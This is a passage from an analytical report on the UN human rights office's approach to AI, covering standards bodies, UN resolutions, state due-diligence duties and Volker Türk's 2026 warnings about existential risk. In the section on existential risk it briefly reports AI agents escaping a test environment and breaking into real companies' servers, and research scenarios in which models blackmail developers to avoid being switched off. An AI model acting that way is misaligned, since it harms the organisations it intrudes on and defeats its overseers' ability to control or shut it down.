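These figures show who took part, but most of them cover internet and telecoms bodies, not the committees that write AI standards. They also do not establish that a different group would have written different standards. Some standards bodies replied that their work is not political, or that human rights reviews would slow it down. The Office's best answer to the first objection is the encryption example. To address the second, it proposed screening new projects so that only those with a high risk to human rights get a full assessment.

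The Office asked standards bodies to publish their working documents free of charge, reduce or waive fees, and monitor the effects of standards after adopting them. It said states should include human rights experts in their delegations and refuse to support standards that could foreseeably help someone violate human rights. It also said states must disregard any adopted standard that conflicts with human rights law. The Czech Republic sent the Office's report to the ITU's governing council, but only for information. The Office announced a project to help carry out the recommendations.

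### Too many reports, too little advice

The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), a resolution adopted without a vote, asked the Office to map what the UN had already written on technology and human rights and identify what was missing. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the Council, reprints the result. The Office counted at least 135 reports touching on digital technology from the special procedures alone.

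The Office concluded that gaps in protection come from a failure to apply existing obligations rather than a lack of them. This fits its long-standing claim that human rights law already covers AI. But a country may still need a good deal of new legislation, because the Office counts the absence of a national law on AI or due diligence as a failure to apply existing obligations.

Scott Campbell presented three main gaps to the Council in July 2024, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights and New and Emerging* (2024). UN bodies did not coordinate enough, so their recommendations could overlap or conflict. Their documents were scattered across several databases with poor search functions. Governments drafting laws and companies planning products had no clear way to ask for detailed advice on their own cases.

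The last gap is probably the most serious for an office without enforcement powers. General reports can influence judges and campaigners. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights cited the Office's 2022 report on encryption when it ruled against a Russian law requiring messaging services to help decrypt users' messages. But a ministry drafting a bill needs to know whether a specific clause is lawful. In WFUNA's reprint, the Office proposes an advisory service that would help governments with laws and policies and give companies its views on their responsibilities. Secretary-General António Guterres had suggested such a service in 2023. In the Council debate, Qatar, speaking for the Gulf states, supported funding for this kind of advice, the Geneva Centre reported.

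### The Global Digital Compact

The Office also contributed to two wider UN processes. One was the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres appointed in October 2023. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the Advisory Body called for AI governance to be based on the UN Charter and international human rights law. Its seven recommendations were about building institutions, such as a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an exchange on AI standards, and did not include a ban or moratorium.

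The second process was the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted that same month. *The Co-facilitators’ Draft Recommendations to the President of the HRC* (2024), from diplomats leading a discussion within the UN Human Rights Council, had called for the Compact to use "unequivocal language" on human rights as the basis for limiting the risks of AI.

The adopted text included much of the language the Office wanted but few of the restrictions. States committed themselves to protecting human rights throughout the life of digital technologies and to refraining from internet shutdowns, which the Office had long opposed. They adopted only the voluntary half of the smart mix for companies, calling on technology firms to carry out due diligence and impact assessments without committing to require these by law. They did not suspend remote biometric recognition,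 spyware or any other technology on the Office's list. The Compact is not a treaty, so its commitments are political and not legally binding.

States also acknowledged the advisory service in the Compact. It offers expert advice and practical guidance to governments, companies and others, but only on request. States gave it no separate budget and expected the Office to run it from existing and voluntary resources, which leaves it vulnerable to funding shortfalls. In December 2025 Türk said that his Office was in "survival mode", with about 90 million dollars less than it needed that year and some 300 jobs lost.

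### The General Assembly takes over

The Office's 2021 call for a ban had more success in the General Assembly. The UN Human Rights Council stressed in its 2023 resolution that some applications of AI present "an unacceptable risk to human rights". That December, the UN General Assembly recognised that some digital technologies are incompatible with human rights law, but only in the preamble of its resolution, which contains no requests to states.

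In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted without a vote its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had proposed. In it, states called on one another to refrain from or cease using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", which is almost the wording of paragraph 59(c) of Bachelet's report. OHCHR has said that the Council and the Assembly took up recommendations from its 2020 and 2021 reports, and the texts support that claim on this point.

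The resolution also covers systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, but it has no equivalent of the Office's moratorium. It names no prohibited system, excludes military AI and is not binding, so a government could vote for it and continue to use facial recognition at protests. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, proposed by China, which focused on helping developing countries build and use AI.

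In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent forums, as states had agreed in the Compact. One is a scientific panel of 40 independent experts, whom the Secretary-General nominates and the Assembly appoints. Its reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so it can present evidence that a type of system discriminates but cannot tell states to stop using it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups, where human rights are one theme alongside safety, capacity-building and open-source software. The Assembly did not put the Office in charge of either forum, but the Office can supply evidence to the panel and argue for restrictions in the Dialogue, as Türk did at the first meeting in July 2026.

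## State duties and existential risk, 2026

In a June 2026 report, the Office argued that governments have a duty to carry out due diligence, as it had asked companies to do for years. In September, Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity itself. The report deals mainly with AI that governments buy and use, while Türk's warnings were about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build. The report's legal reasoning supports some, but not all, of what he asked for.

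### An old duty of states

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 59/11 without a vote in July 2025. The resolution led to a report, which the Office published on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The report mainly argues that AI needs no new legal category, because international law has long required states to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm.

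*State Obligations in the Digital Age*, an analysis by García Salamanca on a University of Valladolid website, traces the Office's argument to two old disputes. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farmland in the US state of Washington. The tribunal held Canada responsible, although a private company ran the smelter. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice did not need to decide who had laid the mines, and held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had warned nobody.

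The most recent legal authority the Office cites is an advisory opinion on the climate emergency, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued in May 2025. The Court described an "enhanced" form of due diligence, under which a state must assess risks comprehensively and in advance, use the best available science, and provide independent monitoring, transparency and a remedy. The Office applied this standard directly to AI.

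The duty begins when a state knows or ought to know of a risk. Researchers have documented algorithmic bias and automation errors for years, so in the Office's view a government can no longer claim not to know about them. The Office also rejects the argument that AI is too complicated for anyone to foresee what it will do, because it sees the features that make AI hard to control as reasons for more care. Its 2021 report described three of these features: opacity, errors at scale and a reliance on personal data. Opacity gets worse when several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, act on one another's results. The fourth is the supply chain, which runs through chipmakers, cloud companies, data brokers and labelling contractors in several countries, so no single state oversees all of it.

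The last step draws on the precautionary principle, under which a state may have to act before it has full proof of harm. If a government cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of an AI system in a sensitive area, due diligence may require it not to deploy the system.

Some of the precedents support this argument better than others. In the two older cases, one state had harmed another, whereas a government that uses AI badly mostly harms people in its own country. The Corfu Channel judgment was also based on what Albania must have known, which is a stricter test than what it ought to have known. The Inter-American opinion is much closer to the Office's position, but it is advisory, and the United States has never ratified the convention the Court interprets.

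### A ministry buys a welfare-screening system

Suppose a social affairs ministry wants software that scores benefit claims for possible fraud. After the Dutch SyRI case, it ought to know that such a system may single out poor neighbourhoods and that secrecy leaves people unable to defend themselves, so its duty of care begins before it signs a contract.

The ministry should first commission an independent human rights impact assessment and consult claimants as well as engineers. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the Office wants such checks to cover collective and cumulative harms. The assessment should therefore examine whether the software would send inspectors to the same streets year after year, even if each visit seemed justified.

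Many countries require public bodies to assess the effects of what they do, but García Salamanca notes that they lack binding standards for buying privately developed AI. The ministry's contract with the supplier would therefore have to give auditors access, require monitoring after delivery, and bar the supplier from using trade secrecy to withhold information when a claimant goes to court. The supplier's cloud host and data labellers may be abroad, where the ministry has no authority, so the contract may be its only means of influencing them.

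Once the system is running, the ministry should list it in a public register, publish the assessment, and let people contest a decision before a human reviewer. The ministry also has to keep checking the results. If the software screens 400,000 claims a month and wrongly flags one in a hundred, 4,000 people could face an investigation before anyone has audited the first month.

If the ministry cannot reduce these risks, it should not use the software. García Salamanca reads this as shifting the burden of proof to the state, which must show that deployment is safe. The court in the SyRI case had asked for less. But a ministry that wants the software has a reason to decide that it has reduced the risks enough, so how well the rule works depends on how independent whoever checks that decision is.

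### From bias to existential risk

Türk's emphasis changed considerably during the year. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, an interviewer asked him for the biggest human rights risks of AI, and he named inequity, then bias and discrimination (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). He also compared AI to Frankenstein's monster, a creation its maker no longer controls, but his example was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar, which concerns the terrible social effects of a product rather than a machine acting against its operators.

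In July he spoke at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He said a new medicine goes through 10 to 15 years of trials and review, and asked whether anyone took the same care with AI. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, he also said human oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to do the job, and the power to change or stop the system. A caseworker who has two minutes for each flagged claim and may not overrule the score would lack at least the required time and authority.

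On 7 September, Türk told the Council that advanced AI might pose "an existential risk to humanity", a fear he said he shared with people in the industry. He did not explain what form the risk would take, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). A spokesperson for the Office added that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She said a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, suggested that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards.

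Katanich reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* that the agents had escaped a supposedly controlled environment, run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full access to one of them. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

According to *UN*, an article by Raja (2026) for the Third World Network, Türk gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": AI that escapes its testing environment, and AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Gizmodo took the second to refer to research that Anthropic published in 2025. If so, the first example carries more weight, because the escapes reached real companies' computers, while the blackmail took place in scenarios that researchers had invented to see what models would do.

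Neither example shows how AI could end humanity, and the Office did not explain how it could. It relied on the judgement of people in the industry. The harms it cited itself, such as power cuts and damaged elections, would be grave but not existential in the usual sense of human extinction or permanent collapse. A week later Türk used the word even more loosely, writing of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives".

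### Red lines and the September letter

In the same speech, Türk called for three measures that he described as needed "at a minimum" or urgently, according to UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*. Countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains should agree on red lines that nobody may cross, an independent party should verify compliance, and the industry should cooperate much more closely on security. He promised to write to the companies within days.

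Türk did not list the red lines. The bans the Office had sought in 2021 covered uses of AI, such as social scoring, that a legislator can describe in a statute. A red line against AI that escapes its tests would cover a model's behaviour, and testers could discover a breach only after a company had built the model. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted that the idea was not new. More than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, had asked governments in September 2025 to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so when Türk spoke.

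His open letter followed on 14 September, in a week of unusual public attention to AI. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within years. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should take the time they need to build safeguards and should have outsiders evaluate their models. The heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him.

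Türk welcomed the proposal but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), which republished the UN's account. He asked states that host frontier AI companies to require those companies to report serious incidents, to verify what their models can do, and to make human rights due diligence compulsory. He said the United States and China in particular should align their rules so that companies cannot profit from laxer rules in either country.

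These demands follow fairly naturally from the June report. After the July incident and so many public warnings from inside the companies, a host state can hardly claim it could not have known of the risk. Incident reports would give it more information, and verification would provide the independent assessment that due diligence requires. The report's final step, however, is for a state to give up a system whose risks it cannot reduce, whereas Türk's three demands would let companies go on building more powerful models while governments watched them more closely. In this respect he asked for less than Bachelet did in 2021, when she called for a moratorium on high-risk systems.

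Over the next two weeks, governments backed both mandatory and voluntary controls on AI. On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The next day company leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, urged the UN Security Council to set safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. But on 29 September President Trump announced that he and a large group of AI company leaders had signed a voluntary accord, which Daily Sabah described as self-policing in its headline, *Top tech CEOs agree to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Türk had just called that approach insufficient. Nothing connects these events to his letter, and they may well have happened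 without it.

### Who owns the computers

On 19 November, at the RightsX summit in Geneva, Türk said that a select few were governing AI in "an almost mediaeval way". According to *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026), he cited five technology companies' ownership of more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity as evidence of a democratic deficit.

The figure matches an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The claim is sound as a statement about ownership, but the percentages are only approximate because the data leave out some owners and count chips by their theoretical top speed.

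Chip ownership is a weaker guide to who controls frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from the large cloud companies, and only Google and Meta both own chips on that scale and build leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-resourced developers use under half of the world's capacity, with OpenAI at 10 to 15 per cent. Much of the rest is used to run other companies' software or to select what people see on Instagram. The developers' share will probably grow, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole.

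Türk's more interesting point in November was a question about the odds that AI will bring down civilisation: "who decides what chances we take?" The question does not depend on the figure, because someone who thinks the odds are tiny can still object that a few executives are setting them for everyone else. A human rights office has something of its own to add here. It has no special knowledge of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does know about consent, participation and accountability.

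### Weapons and military AI

The Office's position on weapons is simpler. In his September speech, Türk joined calls for an urgent ban on "weapons that can take lives without human involvement". He expressed "horror" at reports that Russia had used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and that they had killed three people in August. Reuters had not verified the reports.

Such a ban would not cover most military AI, which recommends targets or sorts intelligence and leaves the final decision to a person. The Office's June report is more relevant to these systems because it lists military applications, along with policing, borders and welfare, among the areas where a state may have to refrain from deploying AI. Few other instruments cover military AI. The EU's AI Act and the General Assembly's first AI resolution both exclude purely military systems.

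Türk's July definition of oversight matters most here. If an officer has twenty seconds to approve a target and cannot check why the software chose it, a ban on full autonomy would not cover the weapon, because a human is formally involved. But the officer would lack the time, and probably the competence, that Türk's definition requires. The armed forces usually keep such details secret, so outsiders have little to examine.

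### Enforcement and the cost of rules

García Salamanca mainly criticizes the June report for basing its recommendations on binding law but proposing no binding way to enforce them. The report ends by inviting states to use the Office's advisory service, which may help governments that lack expertise but will not make unwilling ones act.

The Office relies partly on national bodies to address this. In a speech to national human rights institutions, which are independent public watchdogs in many countries, Türk asked them to document harm from digital technology and use the evidence to seek accountability under existing laws. He also wanted them to campaign for mandatory due diligence on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*. This could work well for a welfare system in a country with an active watchdog and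 independent courts. It is much less useful for frontier AI, because neither the United States nor China has a national institution that meets the UN's standards of independence.

Companies and some governments object that regulation slows innovation. Türk replied in July that there is no trade-off, because people trust medicines, cars and aircraft as a result of safety rules. He is right that trust has commercial value, but safety rules can also delay useful products, and a medicine that takes 15 years to reach the market does not help patients in the meantime. Regulators also test a medicine for a particular illness, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Türk's argument in his September letter is better because he accepts that regulation may have drawbacks. He wrote that nobody should have to surrender their rights in exchange for claims of technological progress.

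### Harms that nobody can point to

Another doubt is whether human rights law suits AI at all. It developed largely around individuals who can show that a state has interfered with their rights. At the July meeting, Morocco's minister delegate, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, said that existing rights "seem insufficient" for a technology spreading so fast. According to the United Nations transcript, she argued that the law mostly regulates things outside people, such as pollution, whereas an algorithm that manipulates a child's mind leaves nothing to measure, and the child may never notice. She thought lawyers should be asking "how to audit our neurons".

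The June report addresses part of this problem. If the state has to look for group-based and cumulative harm before anyone complains, the law no longer depends on a victim who knows what happened. This approach works for discrimination, which an auditor can find by comparing how a system treats different groups. It works less well for manipulation, where nobody has agreed on what to compare, and hardly at all for a future catastrophe whose victims would include people not yet born.

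Human rights law can also be too general to settle a hard case. In November Türk suggested giving AI models the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their task in training. The Declaration protects both privacy and the freedom to seek information, but it doesn't settle whether a model should help a journalist find out if a president is ill. The necessity and proportionality test exists for such conflicts, but two reasonable judges might apply it to this case and disagree.

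### Money and political support

The Office took on this larger subject while it was short of money. In February 2026, two months after Türk reported his Office's budget gap and job losses, Secretary-General António Guterres said the whole UN human rights system was in survival mode after funding cuts, according to News On AIR's *UN Secretary-General Guterres warns that human rights are under unprecedented assault* (2026). Publishing a legal argument is fairly cheap, but verifying what a frontier model can do takes engineers, computing power and access to unreleased systems. Türk looked to host states to arrange this verification.

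In July he won a second four-year term, which Reuters called unprecedented, against opposition from Washington and Moscow. There is no evidence that they opposed him because of AI, and both had other reasons to. In the September speech alone, he demanded accountability for about 23 deaths in US immigration custody and condemned Russia's attacks on Ukraine.

Many other states wanted to discuss the subject. The Council's session that ended in October focused on AI's risks and possible benefits for human rights, according to a Swiss government statement reproduced in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026). But the Trump administration had disengaged from the Council in 2025, accusing it of bias against Israel. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, was therefore no longer taking part when Türk asked host countries to agree on red lines.
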